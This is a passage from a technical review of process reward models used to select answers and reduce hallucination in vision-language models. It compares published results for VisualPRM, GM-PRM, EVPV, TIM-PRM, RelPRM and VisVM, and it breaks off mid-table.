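| InternVL2.5-38B | 44.4% | 50.7% | 6.3 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 46.0% | 51.9% | 5.9 |

Picking one of the eight answers at random gave InternVL2.5-8B an accuracy of 33.0%, about the same as when it gave a single answer, so its gain comes from the selection. That gain lifted the 8B model above the unaided 26B model.

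The gains vary greatly by benchmark. InternVL2.5-78B improved by only 0.7 points on MMMU but by 12.1 on DynaMath, where Wang's group reported accuracy on the worst-case version of each question.

VisualPRM's gains also shrank when Ong and colleagues repeated the test with the same Qwen2.5-VL-7B but with prompts that ask for a description of the image before the reasoning. The gain fell from 3.6 to 2.1 points on MMMU, from 2.5 to 0.3 on MathVista and from 5.9 to 1.5 on MathVision. With Qwen2.5-VL-32B, choosing answers with VisualPRM lowered accuracy on MMMU by 3.6 points. VisualPRM's benefit therefore depends on the policy model and the form of its answers.

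### Comparison with voting and an outcome reward model

Sampling several answers can help even without a PRM, so Wang's group also tried self-consistency and an ORM. They trained the ORM on nearly the same data as VisualPRM, but merged each solution's steps into one and gave it a single label. The table shows average accuracy with InternVL2.5-8B as the policy model.

| Number of answers | Self-consistency | ORM | PRM |
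|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 38.8% | 39.7% | 41.2% |
| 16 | 39.8% | 39.3% | 42.0% |
| 32 | 41.0% | 40.0% | 42.7% |
| 64 | 40.9% | 40.4% | 43.5% |
| 128 | 40.9% | 39.7% | 44.0% |

With eight sampled answers per problem, the PRM outscored self-consistency by 2.4 points and outscored the ORM by 1.5. With 128 answers, its leads were 3.1 and 4.3 points. However, voting alone gained 6.0 points with eight answers, compared with 8.4 for the PRM. Increasing the number of answers from eight to 128 added only 2.8 points to the PRM's score.

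The ORM's accuracy peaked at 64 answers and then fell back to its level at eight. This is probably because each additional wrong answer gives the scorer another chance to make a mistake, and the answer with the highest score is selected even if that score is wrong. Tu and colleagues saw something similar on ViLBench. When the number of candidates rose from eight to 16, accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points with all three untrained VLMs used as scorers, but rose by 0.3 points with both trained PRMs.

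With MiniCPM-V2.6 as the policy model, the ORM's accuracy rose instead of declining, from 35.8% with eight answers to 38.2% with 128. The PRM was still more accurate, at 37.5% and 40.4% respectively. Self-consistency had one clear advantage over the PRM, on DynaMath, where it reached 22.6% with 128 answers from InternVL2.5-8B, compared with 19.4% for the PRM.

### Scoring the whole answer at once

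Ong and colleagues compared three ways of using the PRMs that they had trained on VL-PRM300K:

- Guided step selection is guided decoding with whole steps: the PRM picks the best of several next steps each time.
- Step averaging is Best-of-N with the mean of the step scores.
- In whole-answer scoring, the PRM receives each finished answer as if it were one long step and gives it a single score.

The table shows average accuracy on MMMU, MathVista and two puzzle benchmarks, PuzzleVQA and AlgoPuzzleVQA.

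| Policy model | PRM | Single answer | Guided steps | Step averaging | Whole answer | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3B | 50.2% | 51.3% | 52.7% | 53.4% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7B | 50.2% | 51.7% | 51.0% | 54.0% | 53.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 3B | 47.7% | 51.9% | 52.2% | 54.4% | 53.2% |
| Gemma3-12B | 7B | 47.7% | 52.1% | 52.7% | 55.5% | 53.2% |
| Gemma3-27B | 3B | 51.3% | 56.9% | 57.7% | 59.7% | 59.7% |
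| Gemma3-27B | 7B | 51.3% | 58.9% | 57.5% | 59.2% | 59.7% |

The whole-answer column uses only the PRMs trained on the full dataset. Figures in the published comparison are up to 0.8 points higher because each matches the better result of two PRM versions, one trained on the full dataset and one on a class-balanced subset.

Whole-answer scoring beat step averaging in all six rows, by 0.7 to 3.0 points. Guided step selection beat step averaging in two of them, although Ong's group describes it as consistently the worst method. They suggest that the best-looking next step doesn't always lead to the best solution. The scorer also matters. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B guided its own steps without PRM training, accuracy fell below that of a single answer on all four benchmarks.

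In every row of the results table, majority voting beat both methods that use step scores. Whole-answer scoring clearly beat voting only with Gemma3-12B. The paper's largest gains came from pairing this model with the 7B PRM. Its accuracy rose from 29.1% to 41.1% on AlgoPuzzleVQA, a gain of 12.0 points rather than the printed 4.5, and from 45.0% to 59.0% on PuzzleVQA, a gain of 14.0 points rather than the printed 12.0. Ong and colleagues interpret such jumps as the PRM revealing hidden reasoning ability. But repeated sampling alone brought out most of that ability, since Gemma3-27B reached 69.8% on PuzzleVQA and 42.0% on AlgoPuzzleVQA by voting, slightly more than the 67.6% and 41.1% it reached with the 7B PRM.

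Step labels could make a scorer better even if averaging its step scores is a poor way to use it. A PRM that works best as an ORM still learned from step labels, so that result doesn't show that step scoring is unnecessary. Ong's group didn't train an ORM on the same data as their PRM, but Wang's group did and found it weaker than their PRM.

The best method may also depend on the training data. VL-PRM300K has no labels after the first error, so its PRMs never learned to score steps after a mistake. VisualPRM learned from every step, and it did 0.5 to 1.6 points better with averaging than with whole-answer scoring for three of the four policy models that Ong's group tried. This comparison excludes MathVision, where two of the printed averages don't match their columns. When VisualPRM scored whole answers, all four models lost 1.5 to 2.1 points on MathVista.

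Guided step selection has a different role in image descriptions, which may have no final answer to vote on. Repairing an answer also requires knowing which statement is false, which a score for the whole answer can't identify.

### Correcting the first wrong step

GM-PRM, the scorer built by Zhang and colleagues, tries to make such repairs. It is a 7B model trained on about 20,000 examples of geometry and function problems. For each step, it writes an assessment of the step's purpose, its agreement with the image and its logic. When it finds an error, it also writes a corrected version of the step. With N = 8, the procedure works as follows:

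1. The policy model writes four answers.
2. GM-PRM checks each answer, stops at the first error and writes a replacement for that step.
3. The policy model continues from the accepted steps and the replacement. For an answer without a detected error, it writes a new answer from scratch.
4. GM-PRM checks the four new answers. Among all eight, it selects the one with the highest mean score, considering only answers with no rejected steps if there are any.

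In the cylinder problem, GM-PRM could replace the sentence about the hole with "The cylinder is solid", so the policy model would have no hole to subtract.

Using GM-PRM to choose among sampled answers raised the average accuracy of six policy models on five mathematics benchmarks by 2.9 to 5.9 points. MiniCPM-V2.6-8B gained the most, going from 28.1% to 34.0%, and InternVL3-38B the least, from 49.5% to 52.4%. The baseline was the average accuracy of the sampled answers, so differences in prompting don't explain the gains. On WeMath, GM-PRM also beat self-consistency by 3.5 to 4.9 points with the three policy models tested. Every model gained the most on WeMath, so GM-PRM's lead over self-consistency may be smaller on other benchmarks.

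It is less clear how much the corrections contributed. Zhang's group compared the procedure with ordinary sampling using pass@8, the share of questions for which at least one of eight answers is right. Correction raised pass@8 by only 0.9 to 1.3 points for three policy models. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from selection, though corrections could also make right answers more common among the eight, which pass@8 doesn't measure.

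GM-PRM can also misread the image when it writes a correction. It might replace a true statement with a false one, and the policy model would then continue from the false statement. GM-PRM later scores the answer that contains its own correction, so it may not detect the mistake.

Min and colleagues avoid part of this problem by cutting the answer off at the error and letting the policy model rewrite the rest. With a 3B policy model, the method beat majority voting on BLINK and on V*, another test of visual perception.

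### The ceiling set by the candidates

If all eight answers misread the figure in the same way, no selection rule can recover the right reading. Zhang and colleagues' pass@8 results suggest how often all the candidates fail. InternVL3-8B's sampled answers were right 34.8% of the time. If every question were equally hard and the samples were independent, at least one of eight answers would be right on about 97% of the questions. The actual rate was 65.3%, so all eight answers were wrong on about a third of the questions. Sampling more answers from the same model may not help much with those questions. Pass@8 results don't show whether the failures come from shared misreadings or from problems that are too hard for the model's reasoning.

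Lucky guesses also inflate the ceiling, as they do Monte Carlo labels. On a question with four options, eight random guesses include the right one 90% of the time, but a good scorer may be right to reject a response that only guessed it.

Sampling more varied answers can raise the accuracy that selection can reach, but only up to a point. When Wang's group varied the temperature, which controls the randomness of the policy model's text, accuracy after selection was 40.5% at 0.3, 41.1% at 0.7 and 38.6% at 1.3. They suggest that too little randomness makes the answers too similar, while too much makes each one less accurate.

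Most scorers stay well below the ceiling, which is the share of questions with at least one right answer among the candidates. When GM-PRM chose among eight answers from InternVL3-8B, accuracy reached 40.4%, although 66.2% of questions had at least one right answer. The main exception is VRPRM, which writes an analysis before it judges. Chen and colleagues report that on six benchmarks it raised the accuracy of InternVL2.5-8B from 36.9% to 58.7%, a gain of 21.8 points, compared with 6.1 for VisualPRM in the same test. With VRPRM, the 26B and 38B models gained 23.4 and 23.1 points.

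These gains are possible if the candidates include a right answer about as often as InternVL3-8B's do, but VRPRM would have to choose correctly on most questions where a right answer was available. VRPRM leads VisualPRM by only seven points of macro-F1 in finding faulty steps, which gives little reason to expect a gain more than three times as large. An independent group should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

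### Computation and newer models

In Best-of-N, the policy model uses most of the compute because it generates every answer. Guided step selection needs more calls to the PRM because the PRM scores several candidates at every step. Ong's group found that increasing the number of complete answers from 8 to 16 improved results by about one point.

In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026) measured how long repeated sampling takes. With Qwen3-VL-4B on one NVIDIA H200 chip, self-consistency took 44.8 seconds per question, compared with 5.9 seconds for a single reasoned answer. They emphasise that the small model can match or beat Qwen3-VL-32B when the larger model answers without reasoning. But a single reasoned answer from the 32B model took only 12.2 seconds and was more accurate on all five benchmarks in the comparison, so it is the better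 choice for anyone with enough memory to run the larger model.

The benefit of voting also shrank as the models got larger. Compared with a single reasoned answer, self-consistency raised the five-benchmark average by 5.0 points for Qwen3-VL 2B, 2.6 for 4B, 2.4 for 8B and 1.5 for 32B. A PRM has to improve on voting to justify the extra model. *VisConf* (2026) instead considers judging sampled answers by the policy model's own confidence, which requires no separate scorer. Confidence may be a poor guide when a strong prior causes the misreading, since the model can be most confident in the answer that the prior favors.

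These results leave open whether PRMs help 2026 models trained to reason at length. Sammani's group deliberately used models without such training, and the policy models tested with VisualPRM, GM-PRM and the VL-PRM300K scorers date from 2024 and 2025. The closest evidence comes from Tu and colleagues, who had three VLMs choose among four answers from OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. Average accuracy was 34.9% whether the VLMs used all the step scores or only the last one. Tu's group suspects that the steps in o1's visible answers lack detail, because they leave out the model's actual reasoning. The 3B PRM they trained did improve selection among o1's answers.

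Long visible reasoning would create another difficulty, because a model may make a mistake and then correct it, and a PRM that averages the step scores or takes their minimum would still penalise the abandoned step. The PRM may also need new training data for each generation of policy models. *InternVL3* (2025), which used VisualPRM for Best-of-N, added continuations sampled from the InternVL3 model to the scorer's training set.

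### What higher accuracy implies about hallucination

Selecting more right answers can reduce hallucination, because a misread figure often leads to a wrong result. Suppose that 40% of a model's answers misread the figure, and that 10% of these are right, compared with 60% of the others. Overall accuracy is 40%. If selection raises accuracy to 48% without changing how common misreadings are among right answers or among wrong ones, the share of answers with a misreading falls from 40% to 36%.

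But if the scorer detects only faulty reasoning, accuracy can rise to 48% while 40% of the selected answers still rely on a misreading of the figure. VisualPRM can clearly detect some errors unrelated to images. When Wang's group used it to select InternVL2.5-8B's answers to 500 text-only mathematics problems, the model's score rose by 9.4 points, slightly more than its average gain on the visual benchmarks.

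The most encouraging evidence about perception comes from the version of MathVerse that puts the entire question inside the image. When choosing among eight answers from InternVL2.5-8B, VisualPRM beat self-consistency on this version by 5.3 points, its largest lead on any of the seven benchmarks. But part of the task is reading printed text, and the improvement could also come from better reasoning after a correct reading.

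Sampling and selection appear to help less on perception tests. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (2025) found that self-consistency and Best-of-N with a separate scorer both improved open models, but that the methods it tried brought only small gains in a few categories of MMBench, a perception benchmark. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026) points out that majority voting counts final answers without another look at the image.

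Of the benchmarks in these studies, HallusionBench, which pairs images with edited versions, comes closest to measuring hallucination directly. Sammani and colleagues tested seven Qwen models on it and found that voting changed scores by −0.8 to +1.5 points compared with a single reasoned answer. On LogicVista, voting improved all four Qwen3-VL models by 2.2 to 8.9 points. Voting would produce this pattern if samples from the same model tended to share their misreadings but make different reasoning errors.

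## Experiments that alter the visual evidence

A PRM can identify the answer based on a correct reading of the figure only if its scores depend on the figure, not just on how plausible the text sounds. One test is to change a single word that can be checked only against the image. Another is to keep the text the same and remove, corrupt or edit the visual evidence. If the scores barely change, they depend mainly on the text.

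### How far the wording goes by itself

Reward models that score whole answers can be accurate even without the image. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained such models on three collections of preferred and rejected answers about images, then withheld the images during testing. Accuracy on new examples from the same collection fell by only 2.8 points on average. On one collection, POVID, accuracy without images was still 98.8%.

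POVID's developers made its rejected answers by inserting hallucinations into correct ones, and the insertions often add details that the question didn't ask for. A model can learn to reject irrelevant details without checking whether they are true. Such shortcuts don't transfer well to other collections. Even with the images, average accuracy was 91.4% on the collection used in training and 68.1% on the other two. PRMs trained on inserted errors could learn similar shortcuts.

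In *RelPRM*, Gui, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested VisualPRM for the same weakness. They took 100 questions from VisualProcessBench, the human-labelled test that Wang and colleagues published with VisualPRM, and wrote two steps for each, one describing a relation in the figure and one doing a calculation. They made a false version of each step by changing one phrase or one result. VisualPRM gave the correct version a higher score in 95 of the 100 calculation pairs but in only 64 of the relation pairs. Guessing would get about 50.

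In one triangle problem, changing 20 cos 60° = 10 to 20 cos 60° = 11 lowered the step's score from 0.818 to 0.037. Describing the side next to the marked angle as the side opposite it raised the score from 0.924 to 0.963. The wrong calculation can be detected from the text alone, but detecting the wrong side requires the figure. VisualPRM reads text much more reliably than images, though it does make some use of images, since 64 out of 100 is better than chance.

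VisualPRM's ordinary mistakes are consistent with this. *TIM-PRM* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 57 steps that VisualPRM had misjudged. In the largest category, with 20 steps, it had failed to detect a misreading of the image. Another 19 were harmless opening steps that it had scored too low.

### How EVPV checks visual claims

Explicit Visual Premise Verification (EVPV) separates the question of whether a solution read the image correctly from the question of whether its steps are sound. It comes from *Grounding the Score*, by Wang and colleagues, who are not the group behind VisualPRM. The procedure has five steps:

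1. The policy model writes a solution and states, for each step, the visual fact that the step relies on, or "null" if there is none.
2. A separate model, the extractor, reads the image and the question once and lists the relevant facts: numbers, relations such as "parallel", and the parts of composite figures. Each fact has a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. A program compares each of the policy model's claims with this list and gives it a support p between 0 and 1.
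4. The program combines the M supports into one reliability r for the whole answer, using their geometric mean: r = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_M)^(1/M).
5. A factor α, which depends on r, multiplies the score of every step that relies on the image. The other steps keep their scores.

The factor, or gate, is

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(r − 0.5)))

Supports of 1, 1 and 0.01 give an r of about 0.22, while their ordinary average is 0.67. The gate is then about 0.05, so the visual steps lose almost all their weight. When r is 1, the gate is 0.99 and those weights hardly change.

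This effect is weaker when an answer makes many claims. The program treats a support of zero as one millionth. If one of three claims has no support and the other two have full support, r is 0.01. If one of 20 claims has no support and the rest have full support, r and the gate are both 0.50.

The step scores come from EVPV-PRM, a 7B model trained on 19,490 solutions from VisualPRM400K. It estimates the probability u that a step is correct, and the step's score is 2u − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. EVPV can also use a general VLM as a judge.

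Two human checks suggest that the inputs are fairly good. On 534 questions, 82% of the facts the extractor listed were correct, and it found 92% of the facts needed for the solution. Relations were again the weak point, with about 26% of those listed being wrong. The policy models failed to declare a visual fact for 5.9% of the steps that needed one, and the rate for InternVL2.5-8B was 10.6%.

The matching in step 3 is cruder. It accepts a number within 15% of the extracted one, so reading the cylinder's height as 11 cm instead of 10 cm would pass. For relations, the published formula compares only the type of relation and the words naming the objects, so "AB is greater than CD" and "CD is greater than AB" get the same support. Parts are also matched by shared words. If the policy model names "cylinder" and "hole" as parts and the extractor lists only "cylinder", half the words overlap, and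 the claim about the imaginary hole can get a support of 0.5. The claim would get zero if it were phrased as a number, such as the hole's radius.

### Removing and corrupting the evidence

Wang's group then varied the evidence available to EVPV-PRM on VisualProcessBench:

| Evidence | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Image and extracted facts | 67.46 |
| Image and a caption instead of the facts | 63.38 |
| Image without facts | 62.11 |
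| Image and shuffled facts | 59.82 |
| Facts without the image | 54.93 |
| Neither image nor facts | 48.23 |

EVPV-PRM's verdicts depend on visual evidence. With the image but no facts, it does about as well as VisualPRM (62.0). With neither, it does about as well as random guessing (48.3).

The coin-toss-level score without the image probably exaggerates how much the scorer relies on vision. Some errors in the benchmark, such as a wrong sum, are visible in the text alone, so a scorer that fell back on the text should still catch some of them. The low score suggests that removing the image from a model trained with images disrupted its judgment in general.

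The result with shuffled facts is more informative, because the scorer still had the image but did 2.3 points worse than with no facts at all. It must therefore sometimes have followed the false text instead of the picture. Wang's group also flipped a growing share of the fields in the fact lists at random. Macro-F1 fell steadily for every judge tested, though only slightly while few fields were wrong. The group takes this as causal evidence that accurate facts produce the gain, which seems right. The experiment also shows that a scorer given visual evidence as text inherits the extractor's mistakes.

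When the group dropped facts from the lists, macro-F1 fell to 35.77, far below the 62.11 for an empty list, which makes little sense. The group attributes the drop to incomplete evidence, but an empty list is even less complete. Approving every step would score 40.6 and rejecting every step 24.1, so the scorer may have been giving nearly every step the same verdict, perhaps because of a processing fault.

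### What the gate can change

By the published formulas, the gate can't affect macro-F1 on VisualProcessBench. The metric depends only on whether each step is judged correct or incorrect, and here a step is judged correct if its score is above zero. The gate is always positive, so multiplying a score by it never changes the sign. For example, a factor of 0.1 turns a score of −0.8 into −0.08, and the step is still judged incorrect.

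Macro-F1 should have stayed constant as the gate's midpoint moved from 0.3 to 0.7, but the paper reports that it varied between 66.74 and 67.46. Randomness between runs or a scoring rule that the paper doesn't describe could explain the variation.

A likelier source of EVPV's gain is the list of facts. When the group attached EVPV to general VLMs acting as judges, it also put the extracted facts into their prompts:

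| Judge | Alone | With EVPV |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.57 | 54.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.19 | 59.99 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.51 | 65.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.13 | 68.64 |

These judges return only +1 or −1, so the gate couldn't have changed their verdicts either. Something else must explain the improvement, and the added facts are the obvious candidate. None of the paper's ablations switches off the gate while keeping the facts.

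The gate can matter in Best-of-N, where the size of each score counts. EVPV converts every step score R to (R + 1)/2 and takes the geometric mean over the answer. In the cylinder solution, suppose that steps 1 and 2 rely on the image, the factor is 0.1, and the PRM gives steps 1, 3 and 4 probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90. The effect then depends on whether the PRM noticed the hole:

| PRM's view of step 2 | Step 2, before and after the gate | Whole answer, before and after the gate |
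|---|---|---|
| Approves the hole | 0.9 → 0.09 | 0.92 → 0.70 |
| Rejects the hole | −0.8 → −0.08 | 0.53 → 0.67 |

The gate pulls scores towards zero. This helps when the PRM was fooled into scoring a bad answer positively, but it raises the answer's score when the PRM had correctly scored it negatively. Pulling scores towards zero makes sense when nothing is known about a visual claim, but if the claim contradicts the extracted facts, a negative score should be trusted more. Applying the gate only to positive scores would avoid the problem.

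Because each answer has a single reliability value, r, one misreading of the image also shrinks the scores of the correct visual steps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a separate reliability value for each step.

### Choosing among eight answers

The EVPV paper also reports Best-of-8 results on six benchmarks, but its "Overall" column isn't the mean of the six columns shown. For single answers, for example, it leaves out MMMU. The means over all six are:

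| Policy model | Single answer | VisualPRM | EVPV-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 36.7% | 45.1% | 46.4% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 41.1% | 49.6% | 50.5% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 48.5% | 54.1% | 58.3% |

EVPV-PRM leads VisualPRM by 1.3, 1.0 and 4.2 points. The paper's own averages put the leads at 0.3, 1.0 and 4.5.

Wang's group writes that the improvements are largest on visually demanding benchmarks. On MathVista, EVPV-PRM is 6.5 to 9.6 points ahead of VisualPRM. But on the version of MathVerse that puts the whole question inside the image, it is more than six points behind with the two smaller policy models and only one point ahead with the largest. The prompts may also account for part of the difference, because EVPV's candidates came from a prompt that asks for a visual fact at each step, while the VisualPRM figures appear to repeat results from its developers' own experiments.

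An appendix gives a way to estimate how much the gate contributed. The group ranked answers by the share of steps with a positive score, a rule that the gate can't influence. On the five benchmarks in that comparison, this kept about nine tenths of the gain and came within a point of the standard method for all three policy models. Everything that depends on the size of the scores, including the gate, therefore added less than a point. These results all measure answer accuracy, and the group didn't count false statements about the image in the selected answers.

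### Asking questions about the image

TIM-PRM, the scorer that Kuang's group built, looks up visual evidence while it judges. Their concern is that a VLM asked to confirm a false statement tends to agree with it. TIM-PRM works through a solution step by step:

1. It writes a short plan for what to check in the step.
2. If it needs visual evidence, it sends open questions to a separate VLM, which sees the image but not the solution.
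3. It compares the reply with the step, writes an analysis and labels the step correct, neutral or incorrect.

For the cylinder, TIM-PRM could use the question "What shape is the solid?" instead of "Is there a hole through the solid?" In the paper's example, a solution adds up a product's sales from a heatmap. TIM-PRM queries the four values, gets 119, 177, 116 and 159, and confirms the total of 571.

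The group trained the scorer on about 13,000 solutions, with checks written by a larger VLM, Qwen3-VL-30B. They kept only the checks whose verdicts agreed with confident Monte Carlo labels. Like VRPRM's filter, this one discards cases in which a misreading did not harm the final answer.

| Model | Macro-F1 | F1 for finding the first error |
|---|---|---|
| VisualPRM, in this test | 55.9 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, untrained | 51.1 | 6.0 |
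| TIM-PRM-2B | 60.3 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 61.1 | 17.2 |
| TIM-PRM-8B | 61.7 | 26.4 |

The 8B version of the full system improved macro-F1 by only 0.6 points over the VLM it started from. It was much better than that VLM at finding the first faulty step, although its F1 of 26.4 was still low. VisualPRM had a macro-F1 of 55.9 in this test and 62.0 in its developers' test, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because Kuang and colleagues counted neutral steps as correct.

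It is hard to tell how much the questions contributed. With the 2B scorer, macro-F1 was 58.6 when a 2B model answered the questions, 60.7 with an 8B model and 60.3 with a 30B model. The 8B model did best, although Kuang's group describes the results as steady improvement with size. Even with the 2B model answering, the scorer was 7.5 points above the untrained VLM, so much of the gain may come from training. Giving solutions with errors ten times as much weight in training alone raised macro-F1 from 56.7 to 60.3. The paper doesn't compare open questions with leading ones, or test the trained scorer without the model that answers its questions, so the benefit of avoiding leading questions is plausible but unproven.

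The 8B scorer generated questions on about 21% of steps. VisualProcessBench solutions average 9.4 steps, so this adds about two calls per solution, or about 16 for eight candidates. EVPV needs one extraction for all eight. TIM-PRM also generates a plan and an analysis for every step, so the difference in computation is larger than the difference in calls. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation and report no Best-of-N results.

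### Scoring crops and sketches

Some VLMs now crop, annotate or draw on an image as part of their reasoning. A PRM that scores only text can't detect whether such a model enlarged the right part of the image. *What, Whether and How?* (2026) used three general VLMs as stand-in scorers for this kind of reasoning and had them choose among eight candidates at each stage.

*Discriminative Visual Process Rewards for Scaling Thinking at Test-Time with Images* (ICML 2026) introduces DiscPRM, a PRM trained for the task. It scores the written steps together with the image operations and checks whether the text agrees with the resulting image. If a model cropped the top of the cylinder and then described a hole, DiscPRM could reject the crop for missing the relevant area or the sentence for contradicting the crop. Its training set, VTReward-100K, contains labeled step-by-step visual reasoning. The paper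 also introduces VABench, a benchmark that tests whether PRMs can detect errors in such reasoning.

The abstract reports gains of "over 5%" across benchmarks when DiscPRM selects among sampled answers. These gains are in reasoning performance, not hallucination. Scoring crops and sketches also takes more computation than scoring text alone, since the PRM must process each one as an additional image.

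A model can make a correct crop without using it. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) tested two models that crop images during reasoning, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, and found that replacing the crops with random noise had relatively small effects. A PRM could therefore rightly approve a crop that had almost no influence on the answer. Combining step scores with this replacement test would show which crops affect the answer.

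### Editing the image under a fixed statement

EVPV and TIM-PRM give the scorer extra evidence at inference time. Gui and colleagues instead train the scorer to rely more on the image it already has. Min and colleagues similarly train their PRM, Perceval, to focus on perception.

The RelPRM group generated simple scenes of shapes, charts and arrows with a program, which means that the truth of every statement is known. The program then edited each scene. Moving a square can make "the circle is left of the square" false while leaving "C points to D" true. For a statement whose truth changes, training adds the penalty

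loss = max(0, 1 − (z₊ − z₋))

where z₊ is the raw score, before conversion to a probability, with the image that makes the statement true, and z₋ is the score with the other image. Since the text is identical in both cases, a scorer that judged only the text would always get z₊ = z₋ and a penalty of 1. Another term penalises changes in the score when an edit is irrelevant to the statement.

The group started from VisualPRM and called the result RelPRM. On the 100 pairs from the earlier test, it ranked 82 relation pairs correctly instead of 64, and 97 calculation pairs instead of 95. On the group's benchmark of generated scenes, where guessing scores 50.0, the results were:

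| Scorer | Generated scenes | VisualProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| URSA's PRM | 50.3 | |
| VisualPRM | 58.6 | 62.0 |
| Qwen-VL-PRM-7B | 62.3 | 58.6 |
| VisualPRM with the new labels only | 65.1 | 63.2 |
| RelPRM without the edit-based penalties | 66.7 | 65.1 |
| RelPRM | 68.4 | 66.2 |

Ong's 7B PRM, trained on perception labels, beats VisualPRM on relations even though it does worse on VisualProcessBench. The labels account for about two thirds of RelPRM's gain on the generated scenes, and the edit-based penalties add 1.7 points to the final score. Most of the remaining gain comes from self-distillation, which uses the model's judgment of the image with the distracting objects masked to train its judgment of the full image.

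The improvement carries over only weakly to answer selection. When choosing among eight answers from InternVL2.5-8B, RelPRM averaged 42.7% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 41.2% for VisualPRM. On the version of MathVerse that puts the question inside the image, RelPRM led by only 0.6 points.

RelPRM's scores also depend on wording, and were lowest, at 64.2, for statements phrased in ways that the training data hadn't used. The benchmark averages accuracy over original and edited scenes, so it doesn't show how often a scorer reverses its judgment of the same sentence when the image changes. Reporting that rate, for photographs as well as generated shapes, would show much more directly how far a scorer relies on the image rather than the text.

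## Guiding image descriptions as they are written

A final answer can be right even when a statement leading to it is false, but an image description usually has no final answer. Researchers therefore test scorers for descriptions by counting false content, so studies of these scorers provide the most direct evidence on hallucination. Sentences in a description also depend less on each other than steps in a calculation do, so a scorer can often check each sentence against the image as soon as the VLM writes it.

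### Human labels on parts of a caption

*Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2024) introduced M-HalDetect, a dataset of 16,000 labelled image descriptions first released in 2023. The VLM InstructBLIP generated four descriptions for each of 4,000 MSCOCO photographs. Ten annotators marked segments of these as accurate, inaccurate or "analysis", meaning interpretation that can't be checked against the image, such as a remark about the mood of a street. Absent objects, wrong properties and wrong relations all counted as inaccurate, so the labels cover more kinds of error than CHAIR does.

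The group turned InstructBLIP into a reward model that classifies each sentence. A sentence counts as inaccurate if any segment of it is false. A two-class version, which treated analysis as accurate, classified 79.2% of sentences correctly. But it gave analysis very high scores, so using it to select descriptions would have favoured vague interpretation over description. The group therefore used a three-class version, although its accuracy was lower, at 71.4%.

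A description's score is the average of −log p over its sentences, where p is the probability that a sentence contains no hallucination. Lower scores are better, and the logarithm makes one low-probability sentence count heavily. For example, three sentences with probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.30 score 0.44, while three sentences at 0.73 each score 0.31, although the average probability is the same.

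People then checked descriptions of 50 other photographs. The table shows the share of words that were false, leaving out analysis.

| VLM | Single description | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 29.0% | 18.0% | 13.0% |
| LLaVA | 19.5% | 16.6% | |
| mPLUG-OWL | 52.4% | 29.3% | |

Choosing the description that the scorer ranked highest out of 64 cut InstructBLIP's hallucination rate by 55%. The descriptions it ranked lowest had a rate of 47%, so the scores did track hallucination to some degree. For mPLUG-OWL, the abstract gives a reduction of 57%, but the figures in the table work out to 44%.

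Gunjal and colleagues divided the score by the number of words so that a model couldn't score well by writing nothing. A short, safe description can still get a perfect score, though, and they noticed that some descriptions became slightly more generic. They also call the method too slow for practical use, because the VLM must finish each description before the scorer can reject it.

### A value model that looks ahead

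The Vision Value Model (VisVM) guides the choice of each sentence in an image description. Wang, Yang and colleagues, a different group from those behind VisualPRM and EVPV, introduced it in *Scaling Inference-Time Search with Vision Value Model for Improved Visual Comprehension* (ICCV 2025). The immediate reward for a sentence is its similarity to the image, as measured by CLIP. VisVM predicts this reward plus the rewards of the sentences likely to follow.

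It learns to do so by temporal difference learning, which fits each prediction to the reward just received and the prediction one step later. Training minimises the squared error

loss = (reward + γ × V(next) − V(now))²

where V is the predicted value of a sentence and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

Suppose a photograph shows a table laid for two, with nobody in the room. The VLM proposes two opening sentences, and for simplicity the description ends after one more. With made-up rewards and a γ of 0.9, the values are:

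| Opening sentence | Reward | Likely next sentence | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A table is laid for a romantic dinner." | 0.32 | "A couple sits facing each other." | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| "Two plates and two glasses stand on a table." | 0.30 | "There is a white candle between them." | 0.28 | 0.55 |

CLIP alone would choose the sentence about a romantic dinner, which leads the VLM to invent a couple, while a good value model would choose the one about plates and glasses. If VisVM valued the dinner sentence at 0.60 and the target was 0.43, the squared error would be (0.43 − 0.60)², or about 0.03, and training would lower the estimate.

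Monte Carlo labels also depend on what comes later, but only on whether the final answer is right. VisVM bases its rewards on how well each sentence matches the image, so a hallucination lowers the value even when the task has no final answer. Scoring one sentence at a time also avoids CLIP's 77-token limit.

The formula has two likely side effects. VisVM receives only the image and the current sentence, so it can't penalise a sentence for repeating or contradicting an earlier one. It also adds up the rewards of later sentences, which are normally positive, so it may favour openings that lead to longer descriptions.

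For training data, the group had the VLM write five descriptions for each of 9,215 images and split them into 378,000 pairs of neighbouring sentences. VisVM is a copy of the VLM with an added layer that outputs one number. To write a description, the VLM generates six candidates for the next sentence at different levels of randomness, and VisVM picks the one with the highest value. This repeats until the description ends.

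### VisVM's effect on hallucination

The group tested LLaVA-Next-7B with several kinds of search. In one, GPT-4o chose one of 30 complete descriptions. Another searched sentence by sentence, as VisVM does, but used plain CLIP scores. The third, Monte Carlo tree search, also used CLIP as the reward but tried out continuations several sentences deep before committing to one.

| Method | Captions with an absent object | Share of mentioned objects absent | Hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench | Objects covered |
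|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 32.4% | 5.9% | 52% | 63.9% |
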